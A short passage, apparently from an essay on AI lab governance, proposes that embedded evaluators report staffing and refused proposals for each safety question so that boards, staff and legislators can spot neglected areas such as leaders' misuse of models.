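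The list would have more effect if embedded evaluators reported, for each question, how many people and agents the lab had assigned and whether it had refused any proposals. If a lab had assigned no one to study how its own leaders might misuse its models, the board, the staff or a legislator could see that without measuring chip-hours and ask the chief executive why.
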